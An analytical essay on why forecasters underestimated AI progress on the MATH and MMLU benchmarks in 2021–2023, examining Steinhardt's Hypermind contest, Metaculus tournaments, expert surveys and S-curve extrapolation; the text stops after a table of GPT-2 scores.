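# Why forecasters underpredicted AI benchmark progress in 2021–2023

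## The benchmarks, the forecasts and the size of the misses

Between 2021 and 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) systems improved on several difficult tests much faster than most forecasters had expected. The best-documented case began in August 2021, when the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI systems' scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare AI systems. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, the forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the best system scored 50.3%.

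People who study AI forecasting still cite this episode. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, uses it as evidence that AI experts and superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a record of accuracy on short-range questions) systematically underestimated progress. A handful of questions is limited evidence for a systematic error, and it does not show the cause. Assessing the claim and finding the cause both require knowing what the tests contained and exactly what the forecasters had to predict.

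### Two tests for language models

Two of the four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions in writing.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, built MATH from 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics contests and kept 5,000 of them for testing. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver has to count the different pairs he could pick. The answer is 7, made up of one pair of yellows and six pairs of different colours. A harder problem is to find the product of the real parts of the two solutions of x² + 2x = i, which is (1 − √2)/2. An answer is marked correct only if its final result matches the reference answer,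 ignoring minor differences of format such as 0.5 for 1/2. The problems are not multiple choice, so a model gains almost nothing by guessing.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the test problems to six university students, who had an hour and had to calculate by hand. The one who disliked mathematics solved 8 (40%). A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 (90%) and missed the other two through arithmetic errors. These results are only a rough measure of human performance, because the sample was small and the students were not typical of adults. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, estimated in 2023 that most college-educated adults would get well under half of MATH right.

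The first machine scores ranged from 3.0% to 6.9%. The top score came from OpenAI's GPT-2, a small and already dated model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and extra training on mathematics exercises. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters but no such extra training, scored 5.2% when it was shown a few solved examples first. Even on the easiest of the five difficulty levels, no model scored above about 15%. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that if accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the parameter count, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 had. They concluded that large gains would require new algorithms, and remarked that even 40% would be impressive for a machine. Anyone who looked up MATH in the summer of 2021 would have found a record of 6.9% and this assessment from the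 people who knew the benchmark best.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark known as MMLU, which tests knowledge more than ingenuity. Its 15,908 four-option questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and draw on free online sources such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. In one medical question, a surgeon removes a man's thyroid and has to tie off several blood vessels on the left side of the neck. The patient's calcium is low afterwards, and the test-taker must identify which vessel was damaged. A reader without medical training could do little more than guess the answer, a branch of the thyrocervical trunk that supplies the parathyroid glands, which regulate calcium.

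Unspecialised people score close to chance. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, got 34.5% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile score on each underlying exam and an educated guess where no such figure existed. This estimate represents a panel of strong specialists, each answering in their own field, so no single person could be expected to reach it.

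The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than guessing. The largest scored 43.9% overall, ranging from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%.

The two benchmarks' scales start at different points, which matters when comparing errors on them. A random guesser would score effectively zero on MATH but 25% on MMLU. Expert level on MMLU is about 65 points above guessing, so a ten-point error covers about a sixth of that range.

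The other two benchmarks in the contest concern vision. Something Something v2 consists of short video clips of people handling everyday objects, and the system has to name the action, such as pushing something from left to right. CIFAR-10 is an old collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Ordinary CIFAR-10 was no longer much of a challenge by 2021, so the contest used an adversarial version, in which an attacker makes slight changes to each photograph that a person would barely notice but that are likely to fool the system. The score is the share of photographs that the system still classifies correctly. It measures robustness, while the other three benchmarks measure what a system can do under normal conditions.

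### Forecasts as probability distributions

A useful forecast of a benchmark score assigns probabilities to all the values the score might take. For example, in July 2022 Steinhardt forecast the best MATH score a year later (*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, 2022). His median was 73%, meaning he thought the score was as likely to be above 73% as below it. His 10th percentile was 55%, so he saw a one-in-ten chance of a score no higher than that, and his 90th percentile was 90%. The actual score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution.

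Forecasters often summarise a distribution by its 90% credible interval, the range in which they put a 90% probability that the outcome will fall. It usually runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th and leaves a 5% chance on each side. One outcome outside such an interval proves little, since this ought to happen on one question in ten. Over many questions, though, the share of outcomes inside the intervals should come out near 90%, and a forecaster for whom it does is well calibrated. (Calibration on its own is cheap. Somebody could give absurdly wide intervals on nine questions and an absurdly narrow one on the tenth, and pass. A good forecaster is calibrated with intervals narrow enough to be worth having.)

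Whoever pays for forecasts wants people to report what they actually believe. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that makes this the best policy on average. The simplest case is a yes-or-no question, for instance whether any system will exceed 20% on MATH by a given date. The forecaster reports a probability r, and loses (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. If the forecaster's true belief is q, the loss to expect is

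q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r².

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to r is 2(r − q), so the loss is lowest when r = q. Someone who believes in a 70% chance expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.30 by reporting 100%, and 0.25 by reporting 50%. For a numerical outcome, the payer can apply the same penalty at every threshold (will the score exceed 10%, 11%, and so on) and add up the results. A forecaster is then penalized both for a median in the wrong place and for an interval that is too narrow. Professional forecasters typically earn their money under a rule of this kind.

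### The contest of August 2021

Steinhardt's group ran its contest on Hypermind, a platform where people forecast for money. The contest was open from August to the end of September 2021 (Steinhardt 2022, *AI Forecasting One Year In*). Between 60 and 70 people took part for modest prizes, using an online form that limited how wide some of their distributions could be. They forecast all four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and Hypermind combined their entries into crowd forecasts. Steinhardt calls the participants professional forecasters. Planned Obsolescence calls them superforecasters, which seems loose, since apparently anyone could sign up.

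Forecasters had to predict the highest score that any eligible system would have publicly reported by 30 June of the year in question. On MATH, a system could write out its working before it answered, and its makers could train it on anything except the test problems. The training rule for MMLU was stricter. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, which restates the contest's wording, excludes any system trained specifically on MMLU data. On both benchmarks, the makers could keep the model private if they reported the score in a paper or through an official company channel. Steinhardt, a co-author of both benchmarks, decided doubtful cases on MATH, while those on MMLU were settled by reference to a public leaderboard.

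The best published score on a benchmark never falls, and one team is enough to raise it. Forecasters in 2021 therefore had to predict the performance of the most successful language model in the world, not a typical one. They also had to predict whether its developers would run the benchmark and publish the result before the deadline.

The first four results came in at the end of June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Record in June 2022 | Difference (points) | Inside the 90% interval? |
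|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

Two of the four outcomes fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, compared with an average of 0.4 for a calibrated crowd. Both were on language benchmarks, where the forecasts were too low. The forecasts were also slightly too low on the video benchmark, but slightly too high on the adversarial one.

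The miss on MATH was by far the largest. The forecasters expected the record to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, a gain of 5.8 points. It rose to 50.3%, a gain of 43.4 points and more than seven times what they expected. According to Planned Obsolescence, they thought it extremely unlikely that any model would get above even 20%. Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, set the new record. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Steinhardt later heard that the timing was a coincidence.

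The error on MMLU was less extreme but still large. Forecasters expected the record to rise about 8 points from UnifiedQA's 48.9%, and it rose almost 19. Chinchilla, a model from Google's sister laboratory DeepMind, had reached 67.5% by the end of March 2022, three months before the deadline, so the timing of the deadline doesn't explain the error.

### The later years

The same forecasters had also committed themselves on 2023, 2024 and 2025. For MATH, their numbers from 2021 compare with the records as follows:

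| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | MATH record | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 48.6 |
| June 2024 | 31% | 91.1% | 60.1 |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | at least 42.8 |

The eligibility of these records becomes harder to judge as the methods get more elaborate. OpenAI researchers set the 2023 record of 69.6% with a version of GPT-4 that they had trained further on mathematics. They gained about ten more points by using a second model to pick the best of many attempts, but they had trained that model on data the contest rules did not allow, so the record remains 69.6%.

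The 2024 scores come from Google's May 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, as quoted by Zafar in *Google's Special Secret A.I. Model Is Likely To Beat You*. A version of the model specialised in mathematics scored 91.1% when it produced 256 solutions to each problem and selected one, and 80.6% with a single try. Whether the first score would have counted depends on how Google trained the part that selects the solution, but even the second is nearly 50 points above the forecast of 31%.

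The last row is a lower bound. Barnett (2021) posed a similar question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. It closed on 1 January 2025 at 94.8%. A record cannot fall, so the June figure is at least that, and it is unlikely to be much higher. In May 2025, the top score on a 500-problem selection from MATH was 95.2% in tests run by the firm Vals AI. By January 2026, Vals AI had retired the selection as too easy, with a top score of 96.4%.

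The error grew for two years after the first surprise and then shrank. It shrank because the record score had almost reached the maximum by mid-2024, while the forecast still had a steep year ahead, not because of the forecasters' judgment in 2021. They did expect progress to speed up, with yearly gains of 8, 10 and 21 points after 2022, but they misjudged when the steep part would come.

The forecasters expected a score of about 52% in the middle of 2025. Minerva came within two points of that in the middle of 2022, three years early. Its score also exceeded their 2024 forecast of 31% before the first of the four deadlines had passed.

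For MMLU, the telling comparison uses a revised forecast. Hypermind kept the questions for later years open, so that participants could take the results of June 2022 into account. They had just seen the record beat their estimate by ten points. In July 2022 their median for the following June stood at 72.5%, and Steinhardt objected at the time that this looked too low, on the strength of a short calculation. Chinchilla held the MMLU record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better on the scientific and mathematical subjects: 75.0% against Chinchilla's 54.9%. Those subjects make up 19 of the 57. A single model with the strengths of both would therefore gain

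(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points,

and score 74.2%. So the crowd's central estimate for a year ahead was lower than what one could get by merging two systems that already existed, with no new idea from anyone. Google's Flan-PaLM passed it in October 2022, with 75.2%. In March 2023 came GPT-4, with 86.4%, close to the expert level of 89.8%. The revised forecast missed by 13.9 points, more than the original one had, and the outcome again lay far outside the crowd's distribution.

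The revised forecast for MATH was much better. After Minerva became public, the median for June 2023 rose from 21% to 64.1%, and the outcome of 69.6% fell within the crowd's range. The same forecasters had the same extra year of evidence for the other benchmark, but their forecast for it remained too low.

### What others expected at the time

Steinhardt found Hypermind's forecasts startlingly bold when they came in in 2021, which suggests that the crowd was not unusually timid. He had expected MATH to stay hard for language models for some time, and the forecast of more than 50% by 2025 made him revise his views considerably. He wrote that a system that solved half the problems would impress him, and that one that solved 80% would impress him a great deal. Extrapolating from the crowd's forecasts, he put 80% at around 2028 and called the idea wild. A specialised version of Google's Gemini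 reached 80% in 2024, even with a single try per problem.

Steinhardt wrote in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that his expectations in 2021 were lower than the crowd's and therefore further from the truth, though he had not recorded a numerical forecast that could be scored. He also suspected that the median machine-learning researcher would have done worse than he did. His evidence for this was thin. He relied on his sense of what colleagues thought and his memory of at least one person telling his group that MATH was a pointless dataset because it was so far beyond what models could do. The evidence is firmer for Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part in the contest and published his predictions. He also expected slower progress on MATH than the crowd did, and the result was even more of an outlier on his distribution than on Hypermind's.

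Steinhardt had also commissioned a separate forecast, for about $2,500, from Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its good track record and particular interest in AI. The group predicted the MATH record for 2026, using software that allowed a distribution of any shape. Minerva's 50.3%, reached in 2022, was near the 75th percentile of that forecast, meaning the group saw roughly one chance in four that the record would be any higher in 2026. A final 2026 score of 50.3% would have been consistent with the forecast, but four years of progress were still to come. Samotsvety gave no figure for 2022, though 50.3% would presumably have been far into the upper tail of a forecast for that year.

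Forecasters also underpredicted progress in a larger contest, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Superforecasters gave the actual MATH result a 9.3% probability and experts gave it 21.4%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

There are five main candidate explanations. First, forecasters may have extended past scores in a straight line, although benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve that is flat at the bottom and steep in the middle. Second, they may have started from the current record, 6.9% in the case of MATH, and not moved far enough away from it. Third, progress may have come from techniques that outsiders could hardly have expected, such as getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Fourth, forecasters may have given too little weight to companies' fast-growing spending on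 training. Fifth, records move in jumps, on dates that depend on when laboratories publish. If Google had released Minerva one day later, the MATH record for June 2022 would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

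## Whether the misses show a bias or a flawed contest

All five explanations assume that forecasters tended to predict too little progress. A sceptic can object, with considerable justification, that a few dozen people, working for little pay in an awkward online form, made one bad guess about language models, and that this is too little evidence for a theory.

### How many surprises there were

The Hypermind crowd's forecasts were too low in all four years for MATH and twice for MMLU, but these misses are connected. Both records depend on how good the best language models are, so an unexpectedly fast year for language models raises both. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, traced both 2023 records to GPT-4. In 2022 two different models held the records, but both were large language models, one from Google and the other from its sister laboratory.

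The effect on the statistics is easy to work out. Suppose the crowd was perfectly calibrated, so that each of the four outcomes in June 2022 had a 10% chance of landing outside its 90% interval. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of two or more landing outside was

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 5.2%.

Now suppose that MATH and MMLU always land outside together or not at all, while the two vision benchmarks stay independent. The chance becomes

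0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 10.9%.

A good crowd of forecasters would then have a year this bad about one time in nine. The true figure is presumably between the two, and neither is strong evidence against the forecasters.

The later years of MATH add even less evidence, because one model, Minerva, beat the forecasts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 on the same day.

However, the sceptic's case is weaker when we consider the size of the misses as well as their number. The crowd had treated a score of even 20% on MATH as very unlikely. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 20%, and it happens, that one event favours the second forecaster by twenty to one. One surprise is therefore enough to show that the MATH forecast was bad, though it is very little evidence of how forecasters do on other benchmarks.

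The revised MMLU forecast from the summer of 2022 is closer to a second, separate case, because the crowd had already seen the first results when the forecast closed. Even that is a little uncertain, because a reader of Steinhardt's second review asked whether some participants had left their 2021 entries in place, which would have lowered the median.

### The contest's faults

Steinhardt raised the main objections to the contest himself. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark for all four years. Divided among 60 to 70 participants, that is about $80 each per benchmark, or $20 for each yearly question. That is too little to get most people to spend a day reading machine-learning papers.

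Careless forecasters' mistakes probably don't average out across a crowd when they are predicting a record, which can only stay where it is or rise. The laziest answer is a number close to the present one, which will usually be too low. So poor pay could lead to forecasts that are too low, as they were in the contest on MATH and MMLU.

The best evidence against blaming the misses on low pay is the forecast that Steinhardt bought from Samotsvety. He paid the group half of what all the contestants together could win on a benchmark, but it still gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3%, Minerva's score, in 2026. Better pay may have helped, but it did not lead the group to expect a result like Minerva's.

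The online form was a more specific problem. Hypermind capped the standard deviation (the usual measure of a distribution's width) on some questions. It also let participants draw only a single peak, although two peaks would better fit a record that might either stay the same or jump. Forecasters who were very unsure could not express that uncertainty, and their intervals came out too narrow.

Eli Lifland later estimated how much the form's limits had affected his own forecasts. On MATH he had not reached the cap. He thought he would probably have put more weight on high scores with a freer form, but he was 90% confident that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. On MMLU he had reached the cap, and had complained about it in his notes at the time. He saw a 40% chance that a freer form would have brought the MMLU outcome inside his 90% interval, and thought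 the same might be true of the crowd.

A rough calculation points the same way. For a bell curve centred on the crowd's 12.7% to have its 95th percentile at 50.3%, its standard deviation would have to be

(50.3 − 12.7) / 1.645 = 22.9 points.

Such a curve would put 29% of its probability on scores below zero, so no sensible bell curve around that median could have covered the result. For MMLU the same calculation gives a width of (67.5 − 57.1) / 1.645 = 6.3 points, which is reasonable for a forecast about ten months ahead. The cap may well have turned an ordinary error on MMLU into an apparent failure of calibration. On MATH the problem was the low median, which a cap on width doesn't explain. The cap might even have raised the median, because a forecaster who saw a real chance of a leap but could not draw the long upper tail had a reason to shift the whole curve upwards.

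The remaining possibility is that the forecasters knew too little about machine learning, since professional forecasters mostly work on geopolitics. Steinhardt replied that they had done better than he had, so they were unlikely to be missing some obvious expertise. But he did not write down a number in 2021, which makes his argument less convincing. One contestant thought the traders on Hypermind were less informed than forecasters elsewhere, and suspected that the least informed had made lower forecasts because the site plotted the current score next to the question.

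The revised MMLU forecast partly supports this. On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023, and GPT-4's 86.4% later fell at its 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd's forecast on that date was similar but slightly higher. Hypermind's participants had until 14 August and could have read Steinhardt's reasoning, yet the outcome was far outside their distribution. The second MMLU miss was therefore a failure of Hypermind's crowd, since other people forecast the same number well with no more information.

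### The Metaculus tournament

A larger set of forecasts comes from Metaculus, where participants could combine several curves into one distribution. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation that funds work on the risks of AI, commissioned a tournament there with prize money and 111 questions on AI progress. By June 2023, 69 had resolved. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) took the site's combined forecast when each question closed and noted the percentile at which the true value fell. If forecasters are unbiased and well calibrated, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100. Over all 69 questions, a standard statistical test found no significant departure from an even spread.

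Within the categories they did not. The examples here, from Prieto's data, are typical in direction:

| Category | Forecasts were | Example | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | too low | Finding objects in photographs (COCO), January 2022 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| Numbers of papers | too high | New papers on language processing in the year to January 2022 | 9,582 | 8,066 |
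| Computing hardware | too high | Combined speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers, November 2021 (exaFLOPS) | 3.95 | 3.04 |
| Economic indicators | slightly too high, possibly by chance | Software and information services' share of US GDP, third quarter of 2022 | 3.29% | 3.13% |

The overall result does not prove that forecasters were unbiased, because it averages benchmark questions with largely unrelated ones, and errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Prieto doubted whether some of the other questions measured AI progress at all. Many of the supercomputers on the list mainly run scientific simulations, and the tournament's worst miss was on the value for money of graphics chips, whose prices had shot up after the pandemic.

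Of the 69 questions, 32 concerned benchmarks. On 15 of those, progress exceeded a level that forecasters had given a one-in-four chance of being passed. If the forecasts were unbiased, we would expect this on 8. (The 32 questions are not independent, since the same benchmark often came up at two or three dates.) The lean toward underprediction is clear enough, but the errors were small. Where the score was a percentage, the largest shortfall in the tournament was 5.3 points, on an image-labelling benchmark called PASCAL-Context, far less than the 37.6 points on MATH.

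The forecasts were also not very accurate, despite the prize money. Prieto scored each one by comparing the probability density it gave to the true value with that of a flat distribution over the permitted range. A score of zero means the forecast did no better than the flat distribution. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of the forecasts scored zero or below. Accuracy did not depend on how far ahead the forecasters were looking, at least up to about two years.

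Some earlier evidence points in the opposite direction. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, looked at 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would occur by a given date. The median predictions implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent and the predictions correct, a result that low had a probability of 2.5%. On 16 numerical questions, progress was faster than predicted on eight and slower on eight, although only two outcomes fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution.

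Dillon called this weak evidence that forecasters had expected too much, and warned that the questions were not independent, because a slow spell in AI would affect many of them at once. The same argument therefore weakens both this result and the misses on MATH and MMLU as evidence of bias. The two sets of forecasts also cover different time spans. Half the yes-or-no questions ran for 77 days or less, which is too short for most possible events to happen. A forecaster might easily overestimate progress over two months and still underestimate it over two years.

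Other reviews of Metaculus forecasts provide little evidence about the direction of any bias. Prieto found no bias in an earlier tournament, from late 2019 and early 2020, but only 34 of its questions had resolved. In 2023, Metaculus staff reviewed 152 resolved AI questions and found that the crowd clearly beat simple baselines, but they did not test whether its forecasts erred more in one direction. Hobbhahn (2022), in *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, judged accuracy and calibration to be decent on 22 questions. These fell into the same four categories as Prieto's and date from the same period, so they probably come from the same tournament and should not count as separate evidence.

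### What AI researchers expected

Two large surveys provide evidence from a different group and a different kind of question. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences to take a survey in 2016, and 352 (21%) responded. Among other things, they were asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each respondent saw only a random selection of the milestones, so some had as few as 24 answers.

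As a group, the experts surveyed in 2016 had the overall pace of AI progress about right. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, checked their forecasts in February 2023. Their answers implied that about nine milestones should have been met by then, and Levermore counted ten. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), was 0.21. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would give 0.25. The score would have been worse if the experts had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or two-thirds as long (0.29).

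I should not be leaned on too heavily, this result, because it depends on matters of judgment.

Levermore first judged that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks, then accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot probably could. Counting that one milestone as met would worsen the forecasts' score from 0.21 to 0.24, barely better than answering 50% every time.

Alexander (2023) independently graded the same survey in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later. Despite the even split, the errors followed a pattern much like the one in the Metaculus tournament. Levermore found that AI had moved faster than the experts expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

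The survey's organisers repeated it between 12 June and 3 August 2022 with almost identical questions. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 of about 4,271 researchers responded (17%). This time the answers on language were much too slow. The dates here are Alexander's, and the last column shows how things stood in June 2023:

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 | Achieved |
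|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |

(Grace and colleagues' own summary gives 2026 for the essay. They averaged over two wordings of the question, while Alexander used only the answers to the one that asked for a year.)

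Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none that came later. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because Alexander was grading in 2023 and the earliest median date for any of the 32 milestones was 2024. Any milestone met by then had to be early, and none could be late yet.

The stronger evidence comes from particular answers. Respondents expected AI to master poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019. They also expected five other milestones to take between four and ten years, but Alexander's judges thought OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT met them within months of the survey. Those five are again close to a single surprise, because one system met them all.

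Alexander also noticed that the typical predicted date had become three years later between the surveys, despite six years of rapid progress. Perhaps many respondents choose a date that is a comfortable number of years away, whenever they are asked. If so, the experts of 2016 were partly lucky, because the number they usually choose happened to suit the next six years, but it was far too high in 2022.

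### Language models or benchmarks in general

Adversarial CIFAR-10 is the only benchmark in the Hypermind contest on which forecasters overestimated progress. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that the robustness of AI systems was improving more slowly than their abilities. It is weak evidence about bias, since it is a single error of 3.8 points and the result fell inside the 90% interval. Still, a general tendency to guess low should have produced a low forecast here too. Together with the small miss on the video benchmark, the overestimate suggests that the problem was confined to language models.

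In the Metaculus tournament, however, progress exceeded the level that forecasters had given a one-in-four chance of being passed on 10 of 19 image benchmark questions and 5 of 11 language ones. Some forecasts for older language tests were too high. On WikiSQL, which tests whether a system can turn questions into database queries, the median forecast for February 2023 was 91.6%, but the record was still 87.8%, unchanged since June 2021. Developers may have lost interest. Dillon had also found scores that failed to improve, apparently because nobody had tried. Forecasters therefore seem to have slightly underpredicted progress on both images and language, but overpredicted it on tests that developers neglected, possibly including Adversarial CIFAR-10.

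More recent forecasts show that underprediction is not inevitable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who predicted scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025. Their median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against 40.7%). It was too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark (88% against 80.9%), and 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. These forecasters were not typical, since half of them expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030. People with still bolder expectations have predicted too much progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) evaluates the group's own detailed scenario of very rapid progress, AI 2027, and calculates that quantitative measures advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace.

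The misses of 2022 and 2023 therefore differ greatly in how much remains to be explained. A capped distribution and a modest lean towards low scores are enough to explain the first MMLU error, 10.4 points. Explaining the second, 13.9 points, requires identifying what the Hypermind crowd did wrong that others with the same information did not. The MATH error, 37.6 points, is the hardest to explain. Subtracting five points, about the largest shortfall in the Metaculus tournament, still leaves more than 30 points that neither the pay nor the online form accounts for.

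## Extrapolating in a straight line on the accuracy scale

The simplest possible explanation for those missing thirty points is that forecasters extended a straight line through the early scores. Benchmark scores can only range from 0% to 100%, and they tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the top. A straight line through the early scores will therefore be too low in the middle, while one through the middle scores will be too high near the top. In August 2021 the MATH record was 6.9%, so a straight-line forecast was likely to be too low.

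Extrapolating accuracy in a straight line explains very little of the forecasters' error on MATH. It could explain most of their first error on MMLU, but only if they reasoned in a way that nobody has documented.

### Log-odds

The S-shape comes from the mix of easy and hard problems in a benchmark. Weak models solve only the few easiest problems. The score climbs quickly once models are good enough to solve problems of the difficulty most common in the benchmark. After that, only a few very hard problems remain, perhaps along with some whose reference answers are wrong.

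Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write this as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope α depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the score rises steeply over a small range of C.

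Solving for the part inside the brackets gives the log-odds (or logit) of a score p:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α(C − D).

So if capability rises by the same amount every year, the log-odds do too, and the S-curve becomes a straight line when plotted in log-odds. Suppose the log-odds start at −3 and rise by 1 a year. The scores are then about 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. A forecaster who sees the first two scores and extends a straight line expects 26% in the fourth year, when the score is 50%. One who extends the line from 27% through 50% gets the next year right, then predicts 96% instead of 88%, and then 119% instead of 95%.

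On MMLU a model that knows nothing still scores 25%, so the calculation needs a correction first. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is p = k + 0.25(1 − k), which gives

k = (p − 0.25)/0.75.

Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-3's score from 43.9% to 25.2%, which has log-odds of −1.09. The correction fails for one of the smaller GPT-3 models, which scored 24.9%, slightly worse than guessing. Its share of known answers comes out negative, and a negative share has no log-odds.

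None of this guarantees that capability rises steadily. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind fitted their formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no dates, yet the capability of the leading models rose in roughly a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). But that is an average over many benchmarks, and progress on any one can be much more uneven.

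### The shape of the MATH forecasts

The Hypermind crowd's forecasts for MATH don't rise by about the same number of points each year, as they would if the crowd had extrapolated in a straight line. The table's last two columns connect the crowd's first and last forecasts in four equal steps, first in accuracy and then in log-odds.

| Date | Crowd's forecast | Its log-odds | Equal steps in accuracy | Equal steps in log-odds |
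|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 (record) | 6.9% | −2.60 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| June 2022 | 12.7% | −1.93 | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| June 2023 | 21% | −1.32 | 29.5% | 22.1% |
| June 2024 | 31% | −0.80 | 40.7% | 35.7% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 0.08 | 52% | 52% |

The crowd's forecasts curve upwards, as the lower half of an S-curve should. They are up to 9.7 percentage points away from the straight line in accuracy, but never more than 4.7 points from the straight line in log-odds. Constant growth of 66% a year fits even better, giving 11.4%, 18.9% and 31.4% for the years in between. At low scores, constant growth and a straight line in log-odds are hard to tell apart because 1 − p is close to 1.

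The crowd underestimated the pace of progress. It expected the log-odds to rise by 0.67 in the first year, but Minerva's score of 50.3% raised them by 2.61, about four times as much. No choice of scale would have corrected this error, because an S-curve gives only the shape of the path and the forecaster still has to estimate the speed.

A crowd's central estimate is poor evidence of how its members reasoned, but this one shows that they did not all extrapolate in a straight line. If every contestant had drawn a straight line upwards from 6.9%, the lines would never have crossed again, so the middle line would have stayed in the middle and the median would have been straight. It was not, so some contestants must have forecast differently. They need not have had an S-curve in mind, because if each of them expected one sudden leap but they disagreed about the year, their average would also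 rise smoothly.

In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt quoted his extrapolation of the crowd's forecasts to 80% by about 2028, which looks more like this mistake. It implies a gain of 28 points in three years, right after a year in which the crowd expected a gain of 21. At the crowd's average pace in log-odds, accuracy would have reached 80% in mid-2027. The difference is small and he was only commenting in passing, but it shows how easily someone can project slower progress just before the steepest part of the curve.

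### What there was to extrapolate in 2021

A forecaster needs scores from at least two dates to extend a trend over time, but MATH seems to have had scores from only one. Hendrycks and colleagues published seven results together in March 2021, and a reader of Steinhardt's first review recalled no others from the time of the contest.

The seven results did contain a trend of another kind, in model size. The four versions of GPT-2 with extra mathematical training scored as follows:

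| Parameters | MATH score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 5.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 6.2% |
| 0.7 billion | 6.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% |

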